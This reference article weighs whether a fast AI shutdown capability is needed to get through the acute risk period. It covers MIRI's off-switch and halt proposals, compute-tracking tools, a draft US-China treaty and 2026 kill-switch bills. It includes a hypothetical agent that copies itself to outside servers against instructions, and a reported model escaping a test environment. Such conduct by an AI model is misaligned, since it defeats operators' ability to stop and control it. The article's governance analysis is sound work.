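# Shutting Down Dangerous AI: Is the Ability to Halt Systems Quickly Necessary for Getting Through the Period of Acute Risk?

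## The acute risk period and what a shutdown capability consists of

In AI safety research, the acute risk period is the time when advanced AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe and no lasting protection is in place. A shutdown capability is the technical means, legal authority and practised procedure to stop an AI system from running. Some researchers and lawmakers believe the world cannot get through this period safely without one. Others argue that a shutdown would come too late, that other safeguards could replace the capability, or that it would give someone a dangerous power. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, because people who agree that AI "needs an off switch" may mean anything from closing one software session to suspending AI research in every country.

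### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "acute risk period" goes back at least to a fundraising post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. Humanity would first need a stable period for making large decisions, because irreversible choices made under heavy time pressure would probably go catastrophically wrong. To reach that stable period, somebody had to end the acute risk period, and MIRI expected this to take a "risk-mitigating technology". MIRI thought the most likely source of such a technology was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Developers would limit this AGI to a few specified engineering jobs, align it with their intentions, and give it no more capability than those jobs required.

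A later note, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, explained that the list described what success would most likely look like, and that MIRI did not plan to build AGI. The list hardly mentions shutdown. Its closest condition, which MIRI spelled out in the discussion under the note, is that non-technical managers must not object if the technical leadership "needs to delete a code base or abort the project".

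Seven years later, MIRI (2024) still supported some alignment research, but it now believed that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier research (work on the most capable systems). The organisation had first used the term "acute risk period" with a technological way out in mind and later looked to a political one, so using the term doesn't commit anyone to a view about shutdown.

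The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general account of dangerous periods in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) and some are grey (mixed or moderately harmful), but one may be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's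 population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability opens with a discovery and closes when protection becomes reasonably affordable or the technology is lost again. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently, though sufficiently strong policing and global governance could still stabilise it and prevent a catastrophe. In an unfavourable case, the warning might last only hours or days, and countermeasures might even have to be working before everyone sees the danger. Bostrom concludes that the mechanisms for policing and governance would therefore have to exist beforehand. He was writing about surveillance and governance in general, but advocates of an AI off switch make the same case for building one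 before anyone intends to use it.

Toby Ord, also a philosopher, dates the danger from the atomic bomb. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he called the era since then a "uniquely dangerous span in humanity's journey". In his book *The Precipice*, he says existential security should follow it. *What is existential security*, a forum post that quotes him at length, describes this as a state where the risk of losing humanity's long-term potential "is low and stays low". In Ord's example, a steady risk of 1% per century gives humanity about a hundred more centuries on average. If the risk instead starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is better than 90%. He therefore distinguishes *preserving* humanity's potential, which he likens to fighting the latest fire, from *protecting* it with safeguards that last.

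### Three ways out, and what "necessary" means for each

The literature describes three ways the acute risk period could end, each with a different role for shutdown: a lasting halt, reliably safe AI, or defences strong enough to absorb the harm.

A halt is a coordinated moratorium on frontier AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, describes one that might last decades. Its "off switch" is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let states impose a halt on demand. The ability to stop AI is necessary for this route by definition, since a halt is the use of the off switch. It is less clear whether a halt ends the period of acute risk. Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks, since a halt gives researchers more time but protects only as long as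 it is enforced.

If the acute risk period ends because AI becomes reliably safe, the resulting safety would not depend on shutting systems down. Systems would do what their operators intend and would have corrigibility, the disposition not to resist correction or shutdown. MIRI's 2017 sequence is a version of this in which the safe system then produces the protective technology. Until AI is reliably safe, the ability to stop a system matters because developers may wrongly believe an early model is safe. How much it matters depends on how often developers make that mistake and whether they get a second attempt.

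With strong defences, society screens for pathogens, repairs software and blocks attacks well enough to limit the damage from a misbehaving AI system. Shutdown is then necessary only for harms that the other defences cannot contain. Barnett and Scher doubt that such harms are rare, arguing that biological weapons look much easier to build than to defend against. If they are right, a defence-first strategy still needs a way to cut off an AI system that is helping an attacker.

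Emergency shutdown, the rapid stopping of a particular system that is causing or about to cause serious harm, could get the world through a crisis without ending the period of acute risk, because the underlying danger could remain unchanged. If emergency shutdown works 95% of the time, the chance that it works in all of twenty independent emergencies is about 36%. Ord makes the same point about steady risk over a longer timescale, and it is a reason to doubt that emergency shutdown could ever be sufficient.

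Barnett and Scher agree that the ability to halt AI systems quickly is not sufficient. They do not treat it as strictly necessary either, because governments might halt dangerous development before any catastrophe was imminent. They do regard the capacity for a long halt as indispensable. Someone who accepts their whole argument could therefore still consider a fast kill switch for individual systems useful but optional.

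Most claims in this debate that something is necessary are best read as claims about odds. In its 2017 list, MIRI described the most likely path to a good outcome and acknowledged in a footnote that less likely paths existed. To show that shutdown is necessary in this weaker sense, an advocate has to show that a good outcome is much less likely without it.

### What stopping an AI system involves

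Stopping a dangerous system takes five steps: detecting it, deciding to act, reaching the hardware, stopping the system and keeping it stopped.

Detection may come from the developer's own monitoring or from a victim. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI uses an AI monitor to read its agents' written reasoning and alert staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous.

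Somebody then has to judge whether the alarm is real and whether stopping the system is worth the disruption. OpenAI's default is that responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Governments have no comparable rule. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

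Shutting down an AI system through its hardware requires knowing which machines to switch off. Axios points out that a powerful system runs across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. The relevant hardware is mostly compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the available tools by readiness. They saw no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors. Chips that can verify their own location remotely, one kind of hardware-enabled mechanism, got the lowest grade, which meant that no working prototype existed.

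Stopping a system is fairly simple while it is confined to data centres. The same team could not say whether shutdown is technically feasible once a system has spread to personal computers.

Keeping a system stopped gets less attention than it deserves. An operator can end a process but leave behind valid passwords or a copy of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, as Axios describes it, also blocks the credentials an agent needs. Keeping AI development as a whole stopped would mean monitoring compute for years, and monitoring more of it over time if better algorithms let people do dangerous work with fewer chips.

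All of this depends on what the target is. The table sets out four.

| Target | What must stop | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One agent (an AI system acting on its own through software tools) | A running process and its access to accounts | The model, which can power another agent |
| One deployed model | Every copy serving users, at the developer and at its cloud partners | The weights, including any copies outside the developer's reach |
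| One training run | A computing job in one or a few data centres | Saved versions of the model, and the methods behind it |
| Frontier development as a whole | Dangerous training and deployment in every country | Chips, researchers and algorithmic knowledge |

An operator can stop one agent without anyone else's permission, but no existing body has the authority to stop frontier development everywhere. If a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, the developer can close its own service but cannot control the copies. What needs to be stopped also depends on the danger. Barnett and colleagues note that once a dangerous model exists, restrictions on training matter less, and authorities would have to restrict inference, or running the finished model.

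### The time condition

The steps take time, and the time available may be short. The sections that follow test the competing views against one condition, which is this reference's own framing:

**Shutdown works only if detection time + decision time + execution time is less than the time until the system can no longer be stopped.**

Time is measured from the system's first harmful act. The three terms on the left add up to the response time. Execution covers both reaching the hardware and stopping the system.

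In a hypothetical case, a company uses an agent to manage its servers. At ten on a Friday night, the agent begins setting up copies of itself with an outside provider, against instructions. After six hours, those copies will be running on machines the company cannot reach. If monitoring catches this in three hours, a manager decides within one, and engineers take thirty minutes to cut the agent off, the company responds in four and a half hours, with ninety minutes to spare. If nobody reads the alert until eight on Saturday morning, it will be too late to stop the copies, however fast the engineers work.

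The company could detect or decide faster, or it could lengthen the time available, for instance with spending limits that stretch the agent's six hours to two days. Lengthening the time in this way is containment, which means keeping a system from spreading, gaining resources or acting outside set limits, whether or not anyone switches it off. If the copying took only ten minutes, a procedure that waits for a manager would be too slow, and the company would have to automate the decision or prevent the copying altogether.

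Meeting the condition does not guarantee success, since engineers may act in time but still miss a copy of the system. No one knows the deadline in advance either, and Barnett and Scher list identifying "points of no return" among their open research questions. A prudent operator would therefore want a wide margin of time.

For frontier development as a whole, the same comparison runs over months or years. Barnett and Scher discuss a world in which rival states hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. They argue that this world stays stable only if each state can detect and disrupt a dangerous project before the rival can gain a decisive advantage. A fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far superhuman within days to months, could leave too little time for any treaty body to act. In the limiting case, which Bostrom calls a negative interval, the deadline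 passes before people recognise the danger.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

Most of this was theory until 2026. On 23 July, two members of the US Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* lists further bills from September, including a Stop Rogue AI Act and an AI Emergency Button Act. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's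 *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

There are four competing views on shutdown. MIRI's researchers want an international off switch built before it is needed, followed by a halt to AI development. Many lawmakers want government to be able to shut down individual systems but reject a halt. In MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, Lieu and the Republican Brett Guthrie both back a kill switch and oppose any slowdown. A third group expects shutdown to fail when it matters most. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors AI agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. A fourth group puts more emphasis on other safeguards. Bill Gates, quoted by FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026), calls a kill switch "not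 enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring.

Supporters of a switch also disagree about who should hold it. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would leave it with the companies that own the models and keep every government away from it.

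## The case for an international off switch as a precondition

Barnett and Scher, researchers on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, want infrastructure that would let governments stop frontier AI development in every country, which is the largest of the proposed off switches. They mainly ask humanity to "preserve the option to halt" rather than halt now, and they think this should be uncontroversial even among people who see no reason to stop today.

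### The argument for building it early

Barnett and Scher expect AI systems capable of catastrophe within years or decades, and expect AI to go from roughly human level to superhuman in under ten years, possibly much faster. They also think it could take decades of research to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, partly because developers cannot yet inspect what goals a system has learned in training. If both estimates are right, dangerous systems will arrive before anyone can make them safe, and the world may need a halt to give researchers time to catch up.

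A reader who expects alignment to be easy, or dangerous systems to be a century away, has little reason to accept this step. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that their plans depend on assumptions about both points. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They point out that regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere already take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

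Proponents of an off switch also argue that governments cannot improvise a halt, because they would have to find the chips, agree on which activities to forbid, recruit inspectors and pass laws. Barnett and Scher think that even if world leaders and AI companies decided tomorrow to build an off switch, the work would probably take months or more. They also leave open whether a US president would have the legal power to halt AI development tomorrow.

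An off switch gets harder to build with each year of delay, because there are more chips to find and a smaller group of them is enough to do something dangerous. Barnett and colleagues (2025) cited forecasts that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. They add that states may start hiding facilities once they recognise AI's strategic importance.

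On this argument, governments should build the off switch before they agree to use it, much as Bostrom argued for policing and governance in general. The weakest step is the claim about lead time, which is true of only some halts. Scher and colleagues think authorities could locate the large data centres within days or weeks, so a government that only wanted to cut the power at known sites could move fairly quickly. A selective halt, which stops new training but keeps existing chatbots and medical tools running, needs far more preparation because inspectors must be able to tell what the chips are doing. The argument for building early is strongest for selective halts, which are also the kind that countries could sustain for years.

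Barnett and Scher offer several reasons for people who do not fear extinction to support the off switch. A government that can monitor and restrict frontier AI can also keep it from terrorists, limit the spread of dangerous capabilities and stop unauthorised use. The switch could have several levels, with halts of different length and scope, so that the response to human misuse could differ from the response to a rogue system. Scher and colleagues make the same case to people worried about mass unemployment or a destabilised balance of power.

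Precedent gives only modest support for an international off switch. Barnett and Scher cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but they concede that neither is a close match. Under those treaties, countries gave up technologies with fairly small short-term benefits, whereas the expected economic and military gains from AI are large. Dangerous AI work also runs on the same hardware as harmless work, so a halt would need more intrusive monitoring.

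### Four scenarios, three of them rejected

Barnett and Scher compare their preferred path with three others they consider fairly likely, and rate each for four dangers. One of these is "bad lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
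| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop frontier AI together, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies carry on with little government intervention | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rival states hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to disrupt them | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

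Barnett and Scher give the US National Project the most attention of the three scenarios they reject, because influential people advocate it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, have described versions of it. The US government would take increasing control of domestic AI development, use AI systems to speed up AI research, and aim for superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. It would then turn its lead in AI into an advantage no other country could challenge.

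Barnett and Scher list seven ways this could fail. China might overtake the United States, terrorists might get the technology, or rivals might respond with sabotage or war. Progress might hit hardware or software limits. The systems might be misaligned, the lead might not translate into decisive power, or someone inside the project might use AI to seize control of the government. Their main objection concerns misalignment. Researchers have to move slowly both to notice problems and to solve them, so a hurried project will tend to solve only the easy ones, and it makes no difference which country builds a misaligned system.

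Barnett and Scher consider Light-Touch, the scenario closest to the present, unstable because governments are unlikely to leave AI to company boards once it affects the military balance, and companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by foreign states. They see three ways this scenario could end well: one country gains a commanding lead and imposes control, defensive technology makes other countries' AI harmless, or governments reach an agreement that they can verify. They argue that all three depend on alignment turning out to be fairly easy. They grant that this path delivers economic benefits quickly and is less likely to alarm China than an openly military project.

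They are less sure about Threat of Sabotage. They argue that even if mutual threats kept the peace, countries could still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons and build something misaligned.

The ratings need some caution. They are the team's own judgements, and Barnett and Scher say that the ratings follow mainly from how they describe each scenario. They describe Off Switch and Halt as a scenario in which countries cooperate successfully, so its low scores largely depend on the plan working. The difficulty of securing that cooperation appears in a separate list of drawbacks and does not affect the scores, whereas the National Project scores badly partly because it is likely to fail. A fairer comparison would also rate a halt that starts and then collapses, perhaps after several years in which some countries complied and others built in secret. Barnett and Scher do recognise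 that countries may move between scenarios. For example, leaders frightened by their own National Project could redirect its resources to enforcing a halt.

### Tools for reaching the hardware

Plans for an off switch focus on compute because it is the easiest ingredient of AI to find and count. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that TSMC needs. Two or three firms dominate the high-speed memory that goes into AI chips.

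Authorities would begin by tracking new chips from the factory to the buyer and searching for chips already in use. They would then require owners to keep any large group of chips in a registered data centre. Inspectors would visit to check that the chips match the register, or stay on site permanently. Finally, governments would limit training and check that each site complies. In a 2025 technique for this last step, inspectors would fit slow cables between chips. Training needs much faster connections than inference does, so the data centre could still run existing models, but large training runs would be impractical.

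Barnett and colleagues graded 35 such measures for readiness. They rated fifteen high (no technological hurdle), twelve medium (significant effort needed) and eight low (no working prototype).

| Task | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Track shipments; inspect data centres from time to time or continuously | Gather chips in declared data centres | Chips that verify their own location |
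| Control chip-making | Watch for new factories; verify that a factory has closed | Restrict equipment and materials; inspect factories | Verify that new chips contain the required control features |
| Control chip use | Set limits on compute; monitor or restrict whole data centres | Set limits on capabilities; decide which sites to monitor; make chips that cannot train models efficiently | Controls inside chips; controls in software; monitoring of consumer computers |
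| Watch developers | Compulsory reports; outside testing; espionage; whistleblowers | Inspect safety practices; place auditors inside companies | Automated auditors |
| Stop models spreading | Limit open releases; give access only to selected users | Protect model weights and algorithmic secrets | Models that run only on certain hardware; models that resist retraining |
| Control research | Track key researchers; write a ban on AI research into models' rules of behaviour | Define and ban dangerous research; monitor research | None listed |

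The grades are preliminary and measure technical feasibility, not political or legal feasibility. Espionage and tracking individual researchers score high because governments know how to do both, though many people would object to either.

Authorities could already control whole data centres, but they cannot yet control individual chips remotely. The high grade for restricting whole data centres covers kill switches installed on site, so turning off a known facility requires no new technology. Finding every facility is harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably track sites with about 10,000 top-end chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

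It is also much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing something dangerous. Scher and colleagues see this as a reason to act early. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to check what it is being asked to do, which may be impossible to do reliably. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. Their treaty's design relies on that judgement, which becomes harder to defend with each new generation of models.

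### Switches inside the chip

Hardware-enabled mechanisms would reduce the need for inspectors. A 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that work only while they hold a valid digital licence, which an authority would have to renew regularly. The authority could impose a halt by no longer issuing renewals, without sending a command to every machine. Chips could keep running until their licences expired, so a thirty-day licence would allow a delay of up to thirty days after the decision to stop. That delay is acceptable for a training run that lasts months, but too long for an emergency that unfolds over an afternoon.

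Barnett and colleagues cite work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, secure features that would let others verify a chip's location and status remotely. Barnett and Scher suggest that the same technology might restrict a chip to approved kinds of work. A related idea, the embedded off-switch, would build the authorisation check into the chip's circuits, so the owner could not remove it by changing the software.

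How soon such chips could exist depends on who might attack them. Scher and colleagues use the CNAS estimate for a setting in which capable states might secretly try to break the mechanism but would face serious consequences if caught. For that setting, CNAS estimated that an ideal solution would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions could be ready in months. Replacing older chips might take another four years. Scher and colleagues think engineers could refit existing chips in one or two years if authorities already knew where the chips were.

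In November 2025, more than a year after the CNAS report, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress towards these mechanisms, and they counted the two to five years from that date. The AI Kill Switch Act of 2026 places a duty on developers, so it could fully succeed without adding any new controls to chips.

Nvidia objected in 2025 that a kill switch built into hardware is itself a vulnerability. If a legitimate authority can use the switch to disable a chip, anyone who finds a flaw in it or steals the authority's credentials could do the same. Under a licence scheme, an attacker could block renewals so that chips stop working, or forge them so that forbidden work continues. Blocking renewals would do more harm as more of the economy came to depend on AI chips.

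Supporters of an off switch accept much of this. Barnett and Scher list the security of the switch as an unsolved research problem, with threats including human hackers and a misaligned AI that shuts down other AI systems. They expect every government involved to demand proof that nobody has hidden a backdoor in the chips. Scher and colleagues believe current technology for monitoring chips remotely probably has flaws that owners could exploit. An owner might also decline to install the necessary update.

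The proposal would start without remote deactivation. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to data centres, helped by tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use, heat and network traffic. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing with these methods, the operator would have to turn the chips off until better methods existed. Remote deactivation could be added later, and engineers could design it to require approval from two governments so that a thief with one country's key could not use it alone.

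Nvidia's objection is therefore a good reason to be careful about remote switches, but it does not rule out an off switch that depends on inspectors and physical access to the power supply. Without remote switches, however, governments would need trained people at every site, and countries would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues have drafted a possible international agreement, with articles, definitions and numbers, meant to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a chip performs, and hardware against the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

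| Subject | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ operations |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Any permitted training above 10²² operations | Needs advance reporting and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Must be in a declared and monitored facility |
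| Registering and gathering those chips | Within 120 days, with an updated register every 90 days |
| Moving AI chips | Needs 14 days' notice and approval |
| Inspecting a suspected secret site | Access within 24 hours of the decision, and at most 20 inspections a year in any country |

The highest limit would ban training at the scale that frontier developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of that year. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run, and because later algorithms will produce more capable models with the same computation. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they see no way to measure capabilities before training. Older models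 have a separate limit because many are open-weight, and governments can stop anyone from improving them on a large scale even though they cannot recall the copies already released.

The limit on hardware supports the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small unregistered group of chips could therefore do a little unapproved training, but the training that the treaty bans outright would be impractical. Very few individuals own that much hardware, so the rule would not affect hobbyists.

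These numbers hold only if algorithms don't improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen chips could then produce it in a week. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, while allowing work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no way to make the treaty last without it. They consider the restriction enforceable because so few people do this work. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical.

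The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council, which other states could join later. Every active decision would need consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the system day to day. The head of that body could tighten a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the council approved it. The technical body could also order a pause in an approved training run if monitoring turned up worrying behaviour.

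Because inspecting a suspected secret site requires consensus on the council, either of the two countries most capable of cheating could block an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence operations, giving them everything the technical body learns, and offering asylum to whistleblowers. A blocked inspection would probably also count as a warning. Still, the two countries would keep their promises mostly because they fear each other's response.

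For other violations, the council could demand extra monitoring, require a country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, which gives them a reason to join. As a last resort, the draft allows members to take "Protective Actions" and argues that self-defence may justify acting before a superintelligence exists. An off switch that relies on cooperation is thus backed by a threat of force, and in this respect is closer to Threat of Sabotage than the table of scenarios suggests.

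Under the treaty's disputes procedure, a country accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. This is fast for arms control, where the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a reply, and it may be fast enough to catch a training run that takes months. It would be far too slow to stop a system that is already copying itself, so emergency shutdown would still need separate arrangements.

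Scher and colleagues think the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but they acknowledge its limits. It lets existing chips stay in use, so a country that withdrew could quickly start a forbidden project. It also assumes that AI progress will keep depending on huge amounts of compute. The treaty has to be close to global, since they estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

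They acknowledge that the political will for an international off switch does not exist, and propose working toward one in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building between governments. The restrictions would end when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might mean a years-long record of solving alignment problems, firm controls on misuse, and a global project to develop AI cautiously.

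### Other plans for a halt

Barnett and colleagues compare several other plans for a halt. As they summarise it, *A Narrow Path*, which Andrea Miotti and co-authors published in 2024, seeks to prevent superintelligence for two decades. Governments would license AI development according to how much compute it uses, ban dangerous capabilities such as self-improvement, and require developers to justify the safety of their systems. An international treaty would follow national action. The fixed period is the clearest difference from the MIRI draft, which would last until the danger has passed.

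*Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre (2025), proposes preventing AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose all at once, while allowing powerful tools that lack one of these properties. Controls inside chips would enforce limits on compute, and developers would face heavier legal liability as their systems became more autonomous, general and intelligent. Because the plan uses chips for enforcement, it relies more heavily on technology that Barnett and colleagues gave their lowest grade, and Nvidia's objection applies to it more directly.

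Barnett and colleagues devised the "Last-minute Wake-up" plan, which assumes that leaders do nothing substantial until AI is very advanced and has already caused serious harm. Governments would first deal with the emergency and then monitor compute worldwide. They would also limit research and model releases, and might have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. If dangerous models had already spread, or needed very little compute, governments might have to monitor personal computers too.

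If a late halt could work, an off switch built in advance would help but would not be a strict precondition. Barnett and colleagues do not rule out a late halt, but its form would depend on how much governments had prepared. Authorities with good verification could let harmless work continue, but otherwise they might have to turn the chips off altogether, in the middle of a crisis and at great economic cost. Preparation therefore makes a halt more likely to succeed and cheap enough for leaders to choose.

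A second plan from the same team would stop production of new AI chips and leave existing ones mostly alone. Factories for advanced chips are few, expensive and fragile, and rivals can easily see whether they are operating. The team thinks this could delay dangerous AI by decades if it started soon enough. The plan needs hardly any of the technology that scored low, but it becomes less effective with each year that chip production continues.

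### Can countries build the switch without agreeing to use it?

MIRI's appeal to sceptics depends on separating the ability to halt from a commitment to halting. Some parts of the off switch can be separated this way. Without stopping any research, a government can keep a register of AI chips, train inspectors, settle who has the legal authority to close a data centre and rehearse the procedure. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility of a minimal version that operates only within the United States. A sceptic could support this version for the sake of export controls or counter-terrorism and still oppose any moratorium.

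Other parts restrict AI development from the first day. Barnett and Scher ask how widely AI capabilities could spread before an off switch became infeasible, and any answer implies a limit on what companies may release before that point. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after publication, so preserving the option to halt may mean blocking releases before any halt is called. If algorithmic research continues freely, the compute needed to build a dangerous system also falls each year, until data centres too small for the register are sufficient. To keep the switch working for long, governments would need some of the research limits that a halt would impose.

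Scher and colleagues' view of timing also makes it harder to separate building the switch from using it. They reject waiting and pausing later, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear and because control becomes much harder once a dangerous system exists. If they are right, a government that holds the switch in reserve until the danger is plain will probably use it too late. Accepting their reasoning therefore means committing to an early halt, and supporting the switch only as insurance requires believing that useful warning signs will come in time.

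Building the infrastructure for an off switch would not guarantee that anyone uses it to stop. Barnett and Scher note that export controls, protection of model weights and knowledge of rivals' progress would also help a US National Project. A government could build most of an off switch in the name of caution and then use the parts to win a race. Shared international control would make this harder, so advocates of a halt have reason to care as much about who runs the system as about whether it exists.

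A sceptic about extinction can therefore support chip tracking, registration, inspections and clear legal powers while rejecting limits on research and open releases, without contradiction. Governments could begin this smaller programme now, since shipment tracking and inspections face no technological hurdle. It would give them a usable off switch for large data centres, though the switch's reach would shrink as algorithms improve.

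## The case for government power to shut down individual systems

The off switch that MIRI's researchers propose depends on an agreement between the United States and China. Many American lawmakers favour a power that one government could create alone. With that power, officials could order developers to shut down any system that became dangerous, but developers could keep building more capable AI.

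The sponsors of the best-known bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, see shutdown power as compatible with rapid progress. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who introduced the bill with Ted Lieu, says AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should". In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares control systems to the brakes that let cars go fast. He expects companies that can stop their agents to release products sooner and win customers in riskier markets.

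If Beall is right, companies have a commercial reason to build good shutdown systems even without a law, but a weaker reason to use them. A company that stops its main product loses revenue at once, while outsiders bear much of the harm if the product keeps running, so the company may wait for stronger evidence than the public would want. Supporters therefore want the law both to require companies to keep a working shutdown capability and to let officials order its use.

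Officials who want to shut down an AI system currently have to improvise. Lieu's office points out that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models with advanced hacking abilities. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, that neither federal nor state officials could legally cut off the electricity quickly. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. A statute specifying in advance who may order a shutdown would remove part of that delay.

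An order against one system is also far less disruptive than a halt, because every other system keeps running. But it achieves less, since the developer can start training a similar model the next day. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, welcomes the bill but says more work is needed on the risk of human extinction. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much broader bill to prevent superintelligence. MeriTalk reports that his bill would let courts dissolve offending companies and send individuals to prison for up to 20 years.

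### Graduated measures

Supporters expect some emergencies to need only measures milder than a full shutdown. They borrow these from research on "deployment corrections", the steps a developer can take when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams described the idea in a 2023 paper of that name, drawing on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. They excluded open-weight models and advised developers of other models to keep control over access, maintain a team for such emergencies, and warn business customers in advance that service might be interrupted.

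The AI Kill Switch Act lists five kinds of measure, each with its own weakness.

| Measure | What the operator does | Where it helps | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Slows the model's output, limits users or cuts its compute | Suspicious activity that staff are still investigating | The system keeps acting, only more slowly |
| Restrict | Disables one capability, such as running code | Danger that comes from a single feature | Users or the model may find another route to the same result |
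| Suspend | Takes the model out of service for a time | A serious fault that engineers expect to fix | Every customer loses the service |
| Shut down | Stops the model altogether | Danger that milder measures cannot contain | Services that depend on the model may fail |
| Fall back | Moves dependent services to a backup or an earlier version | Hospitals, banks and others that cannot simply stop | The earlier version may have the same fault |

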